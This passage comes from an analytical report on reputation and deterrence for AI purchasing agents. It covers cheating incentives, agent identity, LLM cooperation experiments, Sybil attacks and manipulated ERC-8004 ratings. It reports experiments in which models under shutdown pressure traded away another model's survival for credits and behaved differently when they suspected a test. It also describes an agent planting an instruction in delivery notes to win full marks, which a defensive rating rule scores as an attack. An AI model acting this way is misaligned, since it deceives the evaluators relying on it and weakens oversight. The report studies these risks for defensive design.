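| 2 | £10 | £16.67 |
| 4 | £10 | £10.00 |
| 5 | £10 | £8.33 |

Honesty is more profitable than cheating once the probation lasts five orders. But every honest newcomer also gives up £50 in profit, and a small firm that expects to fill only four orders has no reason to apply.

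The dues rise quickly if the hospital misses some of the cheating. If it notices only one theft in ten, a supplier can cheat about ten times under each name before it has to start again under a new one. Probation then has to last more than 40 orders, which costs an honest newcomer over £400.

The hospital can treat new agents more leniently only if it can tell that they aren't old offenders. It could require a company registration and a signed supply contract before it admits an agent. A second agent from the same supplier would then inherit the supplier's bad marks, and the supplier could lose them only by setting up a new company, which takes more time and money than registering a new piece of software.

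### When a good reputation is worth exploiting

Whoever holds a valuable reputation has something to lose, but can also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off for an agent that nobody can trace to an accountable owner. The decision-maker in the model could be the software or whoever controls it.

The agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. F measures how well customers rate it, and M measures how much evidence supports the rating. Together they determine v, the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent. In each round, the agent has two options:

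- It can stay honest, earn a fee f on each pound of business, and spend money on quality to improve its rating.
- It can cheat, keep a share θ of the business, pay a reset cost κ, and start the next round with a poor reputation.

The agent values income in the next round at β times the same income now, where β lies between 0 and 1. It compares its total discounted income under each option, including what it could earn after a restart.

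The comparison is simplest when reputations change extremely slowly. An honest agent then keeps its current business indefinitely, and an agent that restarts keeps the small amount v₀ that a new name attracts. If there is no deposit, and the agent would be honest after restarting, honesty pays when

f v / (1 − β) ≥ θv − κ + β f v₀ / (1 − β)

The left side is the value of all the fees the agent would earn by staying honest. The right side is what it could steal today, minus the reset cost, plus the value of its later fees under the new name.

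Gatta and colleagues' standard settings have a fee of 6 percent and let a cheat keep 70 percent of the business. If the best possible reputation brings in £10,000 a month, their other settings correspond to a reset cost of £500 and £100 of monthly business for a new name. The formula then gives these values:

| Monthly business | β | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
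|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0.90 | £600 | £254 |
| £10,000 | 0.90 | £6,000 | £6,554 |
| £10,000 | 0.95 | £12,000 | £6,614 |

With β at 0.90, the agent stays honest until its business passes about £4,460 a month, then cheats, because the 70 percent it can steal is more than the value of all future fees on the same business, which is 0.06 / (1 − 0.90), or 60 percent. A score that brings a reliable agent more work could therefore give it a reason to stop being reliable. With β at 0.95, the future fees are worth 120 percent, so a growing reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

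Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically for reputations that change faster. The simple formula was nearly exact when each round moved the reputation 0.1 percent of the way towards its new value, and became less accurate as that figure rose to 20 percent. The formula overstates the loss from a restart because a real newcomer can rebuild its business.

A restart costs an agent more when customers are slower to trust new names, registration is more expensive, or the agent has more future income at stake. In the second row of the table, a reset cost of £1,054 instead of £500 would be enough to make honesty the more profitable choice. A deposit also helps, although locking up the money makes honest work less profitable.

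The loss also depends on whether the agent can keep using its old name. Suppose an agent has F and M both at 0.9, and each round moves them a tenth of the way towards their new values. If it steals and carries on under the same name, F falls to 0.81 and M hardly changes. Under the formula for v that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations, the agent then keeps 95 percent of its business, compared with about 1 percent if it has to restart. In those simulations, forcing agents to restart generally reduced the number of situations in which cheating was profitable.

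This is another reason for the hospital to keep serious violations out of the average. When it confirms a theft, it could cancel all the credit the agent has earned, so that a long record wouldn't reduce the penalty. The supplier would then have nothing to gain by keeping the old name, and the penalty would again depend on how the hospital treats newcomers.

A good score can also make an honest agent less careful. In the model, an agent that is always honest spends less on quality as its rating rises, because further improvement brings in less new business. But it spends more as the evidence behind its rating grows, because customers then respond more strongly to the rating.

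These results come from theory and simulation, not from data on real agents. The model also leaves out lawsuits and contracts, which matter a great deal to a hospital supplier. It fits best when an anonymous agent handles money and has no owner the hospital can find, which is also when the hospital would be most exposed.

### What the record should follow

The ordering agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, stored memory and the code that connects them. Hu and colleagues point out that the supplier can replace any of these while the agent's name stays the same. They compare the agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship.

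An operator can exploit a reputation system by swapping the parts behind a trusted name, discarding a bad name and starting afresh, or copying a trusted agent and modifying the copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that nobody has a dependable way to tell thousands of structurally identical agents apart. Cloned or altered agents can therefore escape a reputation system while their owners plausibly deny responsibility.

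The hospital has to decide what its record is about, and every choice has a weakness:

| The record follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| One running instance | The record ends when the instance stops, and the next copy starts clean |
| A name or digital key | The supplier can change the software behind it or sell it |
| A model version and its settings | A small change can erase the record, and the supplier escapes blame for its instructions |
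| The operator, meaning the firm that runs the software | One careless customer can damage the record of every agent the firm runs |
| The principal | One bad agent can hide among many good ones, and the record says little about new software |

Identical copies of an agent should share one record, with each order counted once. Suppose the hospital suspends an agent after its second evaded approval. If each running copy has its own record, a supplier with ten copies can evade ten approvals before the hospital suspends any of them. If each copy instead inherits the original's 400 clean orders, the hospital's database will contain 4,000 clean orders when only 400 took place.

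If the supplier gives a copy new instructions, the copy needs its own record of competence. But any earlier misconduct by the supplier is still relevant, because the owner hasn't changed.

Sales create the opposite problem. If the supplier sells its agent to another company, the software may work as before under an owner with different intentions. A dishonest buyer could pay for a trusted name to exploit it. ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry, represents each agent as a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's name and record together. The hospital should require suppliers to report a sale, and it should review the agent's permissions when one happens.

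The hospital needs two records to cover these cases, one for filtering and one for deterrence. Predicting how the next order will go requires a record of this version of the software with these settings, while discouraging misconduct requires a record of the principal, the company that would lose business. The hospital should therefore file evidence of competence under the version and evidence of deliberate misconduct under the principal. When it can't tell whether a violation was a software fault or deliberate, it can enter the violation in both records.

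The hospital also needs to notice when the version changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a link to whoever is liable. A changed fingerprint could prompt a retest. Hu and colleagues similarly favour linking an agent's name to its settings, but acknowledge that somebody has to decide which changes count. If every change to memory counted, an agent that remembers past orders would lose its record with each new order.

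### How language models respond to reputation

Experiments can test whether the software itself responds to a bad record. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents track one another's reputations. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and also assesses its own reputation. If it is especially pleased or displeased with the partner, it can tell other agents. Each agent then decides whether to keep its links to the others, and these links affect whom it meets next.

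Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing problem and an investment game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by letting the other down, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Without RepuNet, cooperation collapsed in all three settings. With it, the agents kept cooperating, and those with good reputations formed close groups that shut out exploiters. Unlike people, the agents were more inclined to pass on good news about one another than bad. A hospital that relied on such agents to warn it about others might get too few warnings.

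When Ren and colleagues removed any one part of the system, cooperation fell, and in some cases it collapsed. Reputation therefore helped as part of a system that included gossip, self-assessment and a choice of partners. The results don't distinguish deterring exploiters from filtering them out, because an agent that shuts out exploiters can cooperate more often even if none of them reform.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect in *CoopEval*. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game called the traveler's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. In some runs, the models played repeatedly with the same partners, while in others they met new partners each round and saw records of how those partners had behaved in the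 last three rounds.

The results use a scale on which 0 is the payoff if everyone behaves selfishly and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| One game with no further arrangement | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners, with a record of their own conduct | 0.32 |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their earlier partners | 0.23 |

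The margins of error are wide, about 0.14 either way for the two middle rows, so the exact gap between repeated play and reputation is uncertain. Both did worse than letting the models delegate to a mediator, which gave 0.70, or sign contracts with payments, which gave 0.80.

The models had good reason to protect their reputations. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points a round, and each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. A player that always cooperated could therefore expect 10 points. A player that exploited its first partner could expect only 7 if everyone else then punished it, with 3 points from the first round and 1 from each later round. The players couldn't change their names. If they could have, and strangers had always trusted newcomers, a player could have expected 15 points by exploiting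 a new partner every round.

But this reasoning holds only if the other players reward a good record, and the models often didn't. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. They exploited partners who had themselves defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. A good record therefore brought a player little benefit, and a model that predicted this had less reason to build one.

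Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, even though a good reputation should matter less when fewer rounds are expected. This suggests that the models weren't mainly weighing future rewards. Tewolde and colleagues think the models may struggle to use long histories, which would also explain why a more detailed record made results worse.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner is less demanding than playing with changing partners. A model that has just lost points to a regular partner can stop cooperating with that partner. When partners change, it has to read a stranger's record, work out why the stranger defected and risk its own reputation by punishing them, because a short record can make a player that punished a cheat look like a cheat itself.

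RepuNet avoided part of this difficulty because its agents could drop a bad partner instead of exploiting it in return. The agents also worked from a short written assessment rather than a list of past moves, and had to think about their own reputations. Any of these differences could explain why reputation helped more in RepuNet, as could the different games and prompts used in the two studies. No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time.

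The hospital's gateway enforces the score automatically, which removes one cause of the poor results in CoopEval. But the hospital still can't assume that the risk of a lower score will make the agent behave better.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested more recent models. They told each model that it had to earn credits to pay for its own upkeep and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose how to divide credits and tasks between itself and another model. In one version, the choice would never be revealed to the other model, while in another, all choices would be visible to models that the deciding model met later.

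GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave away more credits and more of their preferred tasks when their choices were public. But GPT-5.6 Sol was no less willing in public to let another model shut down in exchange for credits, which was a far more harmful choice than the others. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, mostly because it was already generous in private. A reputation score may do little to deter selfishness in a model that already shows little of it.

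Perrault and Wilder described the other model as either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the one making the choice, keeping the rest of the wording the same. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. If one word can change how a model treats its successor, the hospital can't rely on the model to protect the reputation that its next copy will inherit.

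Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly alter these models' behaviour, so the results may not carry over to other settings. The models could also tell that the situation was artificial. In 27 percent of a sample of its public choices, GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test. The experiment shows that some models respond to a sentence about reputation, but in a purchasing system many other things also influence their behaviour.

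### The argument that agents can't ground a reputation

Hu and colleagues think the whole approach rests on a mistaken comparison with people. In their account, reputation works as a loop. People observe conduct, reward or punish it, and record the result, and the record affects who gets work in future. The loop needs eight conditions:

- The party keeps the same identity.
- Its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
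- The same parties meet repeatedly.
- Both the party and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its conduct.
- It experiences a bad reputation as a cost.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from its punishment.

Hu and colleagues argue that people meet these conditions because they have bodies that persist, suffer and can't be copied. Language-model agents lack this foundation because their parts can be replaced, a prompt can change their character, their memory can be detached, and they can be copied with almost no effort. Hu and colleagues compare them to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have distinct personality states that may have gaps in memory between them. Courts have long struggled to decide how to hold such a person responsible for what one personality state did. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they don't even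 have a single shared body.

A "virtual jail" illustrates the problem of punishing an AI agent. An operator could tell an agent that it had been punished for misconduct, and the agent might reply with regret and promise to improve. But its model's weights wouldn't change, so the agent would remember nothing of the punishment once the operator cleared the conversation. Deleting the agent wouldn't protect anyone either, because the operator could start an identical copy within seconds.

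This is a strong argument against expecting an agent to learn from a bad reputation, but a weaker one against deterrence in general, because an agent can respond to a warning without remembering a punishment. The supplier could include the hospital's penalties in the instructions for every new session. Perrault and Wilder's models never experienced a bad reputation, yet a sentence about future visibility changed what two of them did. The effect depended on the prompt, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that the agent has no stable interest to protect.

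The argument also applies less to filtering. The hospital can keep records on the agent's behalf, and its contract with the supplier can make a new identity expensive. Hu and colleagues reply that ordinary products, unlike agents, are physically stable and have manufacturers who are liable for defects. That objection applies only to records made before an update.

They make a similar objection to RepuNet. Its agents had persistent identities and stable settings, and nobody was trying to manipulate them. They think the experiment shows that reputation works under those conditions, which open networks of agents don't guarantee. A hospital has more control, because it decides which agents to admit and can require notice of changes.

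The most direct reply to Hu and colleagues is that the hospital wants to deter the supplier. Hu and colleagues accept that deterrence works where an identifiable operator can bear the consequences, but they expect such cases to become less common. As agents delegate to other agents, the human at the end of the chain may take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case, an agent has no principal at all, for example because another agent created it or because it kept running after its owner abandoned it.

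The hospital can largely avoid the extreme case by refusing agents without a verified principal. Long chains of agents are harder to handle. If the supplier's ordering agent gets its forecasts from a second company's agent, which uses data from a third, a bad record may punish the supplier for a mistake it couldn't have found. But the supplier chose the forecasting company and can replace it, so the record can still influence that choice.

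Hu and colleagues' answer to another objection also supports the case for deterring the principal. Companies have no bodies, yet they care about their reputations. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the people behind them, such as shareholders who lose money and employees who lose jobs. The supplier's agent has the same people behind it.

### What the supplier stands to lose

A low score doesn't automatically cost those people anything. Under the rules described so far, it mainly leads the hospital to review more orders. The hospital pays for the reviews, and the supplier still delivers the gloves and gets paid. A bad record deters the supplier only if the hospital charges for the extra reviews, delays payment or buys elsewhere.

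Suppose the supplier fills 1,000 orders a year, each worth £50, and makes £10 profit on each. If it pads every order by 5 percent, it earns another 50p per order, or £500 a year. If the hospital notices, it gives 30 percent of its orders to a competitor for a year, which costs the supplier £3,000. Padding then loses money on average only if the hospital has at least a 17 percent chance of noticing. At 10 percent, the expected loss is £300, which is less than the £500 the supplier gains.

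The threat also has to be believable. If no other company can supply the same catheters, both sides know the hospital will keep ordering, whatever the score. The hospital can still set tighter limits on the agent, but it has little power to punish the supplier. A second approved supplier, even one that receives few orders, would make the score a stronger deterrent.

Even when a bad record loses the supplier money, the person who makes the decision may not bear the loss. A sales manager who earns a bonus on this quarter's volume may welcome padded orders and leave before the hospital reacts. The supplier can correct this by reducing the bonus for disputed orders. The hospital can help by reporting violations to the supplier's management instead of only lowering the agent's score in its own gateway.

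The loss may also reach the company that developed the model, because suppliers can switch to a model that gets them into less trouble. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of selection by letting models that earned more points gradually replace those that earned fewer. With repeated play, the average result rose from 0.59 to 0.99. The mix of models changed, so no individual model had to learn from punishment. The researchers couldn't run the same test for reputation, where partners constantly change, so the effect of selection there is unknown.

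Sharing reports can turn a weak deterrent into a strong one. Suppose the supplier serves ten similar hospitals and pads orders at all of them, which earns it £5,000 a year. If each hospital independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. If all ten then move 30 percent of their orders elsewhere, the supplier loses £30,000, so its expected loss is about £19,500. But one false report that all ten hospitals believed would cost an honest supplier the same £30,000.

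## Whether reports from other domains can be believed

When ten hospitals share reports and act on them, a false accusation can make a supplier lose business at all ten, and a false recommendation can expose them all to a bad agent. Sharing is therefore worth the risk only if most reports are true or the hospitals can tell which ones are false.

### How reports go wrong

Clinic C, which the supplier's parent company partly owns, could report 200 flawless orders that nobody checked. A rival supplier could ask a friendly customer to report evasions that never happened. A hospital could also blame the agent by mistake, for instance when the hospital's own software duplicates an order.

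Hospital B has a reason to soften its report, or not to send one, if the supplier can retaliate by putting complaining hospitals last in the queue during a shortage. The supplier might also sue B for defamation or breach of contract, and the report would reveal that B's own checks had let a bad order through.

Hospitals that withhold bad news can mislead other hospitals even if every report they send is true. Suppose an agent evades approvals at five hospitals out of ten, and hospitals report bad news 30 percent of the time and good news 90 percent of the time. On average, the network receives 4.5 good reports and 1.5 bad ones, so the agent seems to have evaded approvals at a quarter of the hospitals instead of half. Discounting unreliable reporters doesn't help, because none of these hospitals lied.

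Negative reports can also be hard to find after they have been shared. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. In a test with 894 descriptions of past tasks, Cairn's search listed the tool or data source used for the task among its first five results 65 percent of the time. The rate was 34 percent for tools and data sources with mostly negative ratings and 72 percent for the rest. Complaints resemble a description of the task less closely than success stories do. A hospital that searches such a service for an agent to order catheters may therefore miss the warnings about a bad one.

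If a language model writes the reports, the agent under review can try to influence them. The supplier's agent could add a sentence to its delivery notes telling the model to give it full marks. Cairn's instructions tell the rating model to treat any such attempt as harmful and give it a score of zero. When Chard and colleagues had a model rate 14,966 comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it flagged 18 attempts, not counting any that worked.

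### Fake reporters and the hospital's own vantage point

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence. Suppose the hospital gives every unfamiliar reporter a weight of 0.1 and lets each add at most 40 events to the hospital's count. Clinic C alone can then add 40 good orders. If C's owner registers fifty fake clinics and each reports 400 good orders, together they add 2,000. The ordering agent's score rises from 0.85 to more than 0.99, although no reporter has exceeded the cap.

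In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied which scoring methods can resist fake identities. They represented each party as a point and used numbered arrows between points to show how much one party trusts another. A reputation function computes a score for each party from this network. The function is symmetric if it uses only the arrows and their numbers, so that no party has a special role.

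No symmetric function that tells good parties from bad ones can be Sybilproof. In the proof, an attacker copies the entire network, with a fake party for every real one and a fake arrow for every real arrow. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so a symmetric function must give the fake version of the most trusted party the same reputation as the real one.

An asymmetric function avoids this by calculating trust outward from one party. If that party is the hospital, the copied network gets no trust, because no arrow leads into it from the hospital or from anyone the hospital trusts. Cheng and Friedman showed that such a function can be Sybilproof if an attacker can't increase the trust it receives by lengthening a chain of trust or splitting it into several.

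Maximum flow is one function that prevents attackers from raising their own value with fake identities. It treats each arrow as a pipe with a limited capacity. If the hospital trusts C with 4 units and nobody else trusts C, C and all its fakes can receive at most 4 units. AgentValve, the credit network by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, uses the same principle.

Under maximum flow, C can still lower someone else's reputation by splitting into two identities. Suppose the hospital trusts B with 3 units and C with 4, and C trusts B with 2. B then receives 5 units, 3 directly and 2 through C, and ranks above C, which has 4. If one of C's identities receives the hospital's trust and the other vouches for B, with no arrow between them, B drops to 3 and C moves ahead. A function that counts only the strongest single path prevents this, because B gets 3 in both cases. But it would give ten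 independent recommendations no more weight than the strongest one.

These results explain why the hospital should weight each report by its own experience with the reporter instead of relying on a public total. They concern only fake identities, though, so C could still lie and be believed to the extent that the hospital already trusts it.

### An open registry of agent ratings

The main field evidence comes from ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. Its identity registry gives each agent a token that links to a file describing its services, and its reputation registry stores ratings. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two other blockchains, a few days later.

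A rating consists of a number, two free-form tags describing what the number measures, and an optional link to a file that can include proof of payment. Any account except those of an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate that agent. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, though the originals stay visible, and anyone can attach a reply. The person consulting the registry chooses which reviewers to include, and the registry calculates a plain average of their ratings.

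Ethereum published a different version of the standard, which requires the agent to authorise each reviewer first. According to its text, this only partly prevents spam, since an agent can authorise its own fake reviewers. An agent could also refuse to authorise a customer who seemed likely to complain. The live registry is therefore more open to fake praise, but it probably receives more genuine complaints than this version would.

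Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings, and asked whether an agent's average rating met four conditions:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A small number of dishonest ratings can't move the average wherever they like.
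- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

It met none of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
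| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Even ratings with the same tag used different scales. Under the tag "review", some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. Another 730 ratings on Base recorded revenue, mostly in the hundreds or thousands, so averaging them with scores out of 100 would be meaningless.

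The registry doesn't require evidence for a rating, so a rating without any may still be true. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of payment elsewhere. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base didn't link to a registration file, where a customer would normally find out how to reach them.

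### What it costs to move a score

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single rating can move an agent's average to almost any value. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 prevents this but still leaves manipulation cheap. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker adds k ratings at the maximum, v. The new average is (nm + kv)/(n + k). For it to reach a threshold τ, the attacker needs

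k = n(τ − m) / (v − τ), rounded up

Raising the average of 40 ratings from 85 to a threshold of 90 takes 40 × 5 / 10 = 20 perfect ratings. The table applies the formula to other cases, using the median cost of a rating.

| Existing ratings | Average | Threshold | Perfect ratings needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 90 | 2 | $0.01 | $0.11 |
| 40 | 85 | 90 | 20 | $0.05 | $1.10 |
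| 40 | 85 | 95 | 80 | $0.22 | $4.40 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 90 | 500 | $1.35 | $27.50 |

A higher threshold or a longer record makes the attack harder, but most agents had only a few ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed five or fewer.

False blame can take even less effort. If the threshold is 90, an agent with 40 ratings that average 95 falls below it after three ratings of zero, because 3,800/43 is 88.4. A zero is 90 points below the threshold, while a perfect rating is only 10 points above it. A hospital that sets a high threshold to keep out bad agents therefore makes it easier for a rival to get a good agent excluded.

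Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to an agent's income, but that income doesn't show how much anyone profited from a false rating. Xiong and colleagues also didn't measure whether the false ratings caused any customer to lose money.

### How reliable are the flags?

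Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's account. They grouped reviewers whose accounts led back to the same original funder, even across different blockchains. A shared funder is a reasonable clue, because someone who creates fifty accounts has to fund them all and often does so from one source.

Unrelated people can share a funder too. Many people buy their first coins from a large exchange, which may send coins to thousands of customers from the same account. A company that helps new users get started may also fund their accounts. Xiong and colleagues excluded automated contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges, so some of the flagged reviewers may be independent. The method can also miss attackers who fund each account from a different source.

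Some groups behaved in ways that are unlikely to be coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, almost three-quarters of all ratings there, and 73 percent of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. But these are selected cases, and nobody has checked a random sample of the flagged reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even if half the flagged reviewers on Base were independent, about 45 percent of all reviewers there would still be coordinated.

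The flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points for agents that also had unflagged ratings, but lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, agents with registrations that appeared to work gained most, which would make sense if the manipulators wanted to attract customers. On Base, the flagged reviewers rated nearly everything, including agents with no registration file.

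A later count suggests that ratings still came from a concentrated group of reviewers. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey they have since updated, counted 505,567 ratings from 21,872 addresses up to 1 September 2026. By then BNB Smart Chain had 29,626 ratings, barely more than in May, while Base had roughly 460,000. One address had written every rating on Gnosis, a smaller blockchain. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers were coordinated, and a few busy reviewers could in principle be honest. But a hospital that looked only at the number of ratings couldn't tell how few people had written them.

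### What this shows about hospitals that know each other

Ten hospitals that have signed an agreement don't face the same threat. Each has a building, a licence and staff, so nobody can create fifty more for a few cents. The share of coordinated reviewers on Base therefore can't be used to estimate how often a known hospital would lie. ERC-8004's designers also expect users to choose which reviewers to believe, and a hospital that counted only the other nine's ratings would ignore the fakes.

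The hospitals could still repeat some of the registry's mistakes, such as using different scales, accepting evidence that nobody verifies, or averaging everything into one number. Scores with the same label may also be unrelated across domains. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two average scores. Fake ratings and different scales could explain this, so it isn't evidence that an agent's real conduct differs between domains.

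In a small circle, a few dishonest members can outnumber the honest ones on a particular question. If only three of the ten hospitals have dealt with a supplier, and the supplier's parent company owns part of two of those three, most of the evidence about that supplier comes from reporters with a conflict of interest.

### When dishonest raters become the majority

Chard and colleagues tested this kind of problem by simulating agents that choose one another for tasks and then rate the results. They used a beta score in which old evidence loses half its weight every three days, and which stays close to 0.5 until there is enough evidence to move it. They ran each experiment 100 times with six types of agent:

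| Type | How it works | How it rates others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correctly | Truthfully |
| Faulty | Correctly some of the time | Truthfully |
| Persistent liar | Always incorrectly | Truthfully |
| Slanderer | Always incorrectly | Gives everyone zero |
| Colluder | Correctly only for its allies | Gives allies full marks and everyone else zero |
| Camouflaged | Correctly at first, then incorrectly | Truthfully |

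When raters were truthful, faulty agents' final scores differed from their actual success rates by an average of only 0.017. The system caught 95 percent of camouflaged agents before the simulation ended, and it caught the rest when the simulation ran longer.

Dishonest ratings did little damage while dishonest raters were a minority. Slanderers in the minority caused almost no false accusations, because each honest agent had more truthful ratings than false ones. As slanderers approached half the population, false accusations rose steeply until nearly every honest agent had a bad score. Colluding groups also became very hard to detect once they were no longer a minority.

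This sudden failure follows from counting every rater equally. A hospital that weights reports by how much it trusts each rater could withstand a dishonest majority, but only if it had reasons to trust the honest minority more before the attack began. The simulation also made honest rating easy, because an honest agent always knew at once whether a task had succeeded, whereas a hospital may wait months to find out that an agent ordered too much.

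Strict filters caused a different failure: they made the system much worse at detecting persistent liars. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of culprits caught, and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone who had a score below 0.5 or too little evidence.

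The filter cut off new evidence about agents that scored below 0.5. Suppose a liar does one job and gets a zero. With the simulation's settings, its score falls only to 0.47, because one rating is weak evidence. That is below 0.5, so nobody hires it again or learns whether the rating was typical. As the rating loses weight over time, the score moves back towards 0.5.

Refusing the liar may be enough for the hospital, since it avoids the bad orders without having to prove anything. The greater danger is to an honest agent that received one false score of zero and cannot show that it was a mistake. The hospital can avoid this by letting agents with weak or disputed records place a few small orders and reviewing every one.

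### What eBay and credit reports show

Retaliation was a serious problem on eBay even though a single company ran the ratings. Buyers and sellers once rated each other, and each could see the other's rating before giving their own. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) found that traders often returned the rating they had received. A buyer who complained risked a complaint in return, so some dissatisfied buyers did not complain. This helps explain why Resnick and Zeckhauser had found such positive and closely matched ratings.

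Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies in laboratory markets. One kept both ratings hidden until both traders had submitted them or the deadline had passed. The other let buyers give an additional rating that sellers couldn't answer. Both remedies made the ratings more informative and trade more efficient. eBay introduced one-sided detailed ratings in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

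Hospitals could similarly submit reports on fixed dates and reveal them all at once. They could also require every member to report each quarter, even those with no complaints. A missing report would then be visible, and the first hospital to complain wouldn't stand out as much. But a supplier could still punish a hospital by delivering late.

Credit reports can contain many mistakes even though the companies supplying the information are known and have no obvious reason to lie. In a 2012 study for Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26 percent found and disputed at least one error that might affect their credit score. At least one bureau then changed a report for 21 percent of all participants. About 13 percent of participants had their score change as a result, and about 5 percent had it rise enough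 that they might get a cheaper loan.

Some of those changes may have altered accurate details, since a bureau can delete an entry it can't confirm. Even so, identifying the reporter doesn't make a report accurate. The hospitals' error rate could be higher, because judging whether an agent broke a purchasing rule is harder than recording a missed payment, or lower, because hospitals would have far fewer records to keep.

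### Proof that the order happened

The most direct defence against invented reports is to require evidence of each order. Hospital B could attach an order record signed by both sides, as in Kroehl's system. Someone who has never dealt with the supplier couldn't produce one.

A domain that receives a report has to verify the evidence attached to it. On Base, 92.6 percent of the ratings submitted with a claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry never checked the proof field, so reviewers could type anything into it. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting a rating only if the reviewer has a verified payment or task record with that agent.

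Even a real payment can be part of a fraud, because a supplier can pay itself. Shen and colleagues found that a payment system for agents recorded $103,687 in transfers on one day in December 2025, and that at least 42 percent of this was the same money passing from account to account. If clinic C and the supplier have the same owner, they can sign for any number of imaginary orders. The hospital would then need evidence from someone independent of both, such as the courier that delivered the goods.

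### Caps, medians and accusations

A cap on each reporter's influence prevents one hospital from overwhelming the rest. Such a cap would have mattered in ERC-8004, where one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. But fifty fake clinics would each have a separate cap, so a single cap has to cover everything under one owner. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping groups of related accounts for this reason. Hospitals could identify these groups more reliably from company ownership records than from payment trails.

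Taking the median of the reports limits the effect of an extreme one. Suppose four hospitals report compliance rates of 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88, and a fifth falsely reports 0. The mean is 0.72, but the median is 0.90. An attacker needs about half the reports to control the median completely. The median therefore offers little protection when reports are scarce, as on Ethereum, where agents had an average of two ratings each.

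A median also hides a true warning if only one hospital has noticed the problem. Hospitals should therefore use medians for routine performance, such as the accuracy of quantities, and look at each accusation of serious misconduct separately. They could check the agent more closely as soon as an accusation arrives, but would not refuse to deal with it until someone had examined the evidence.

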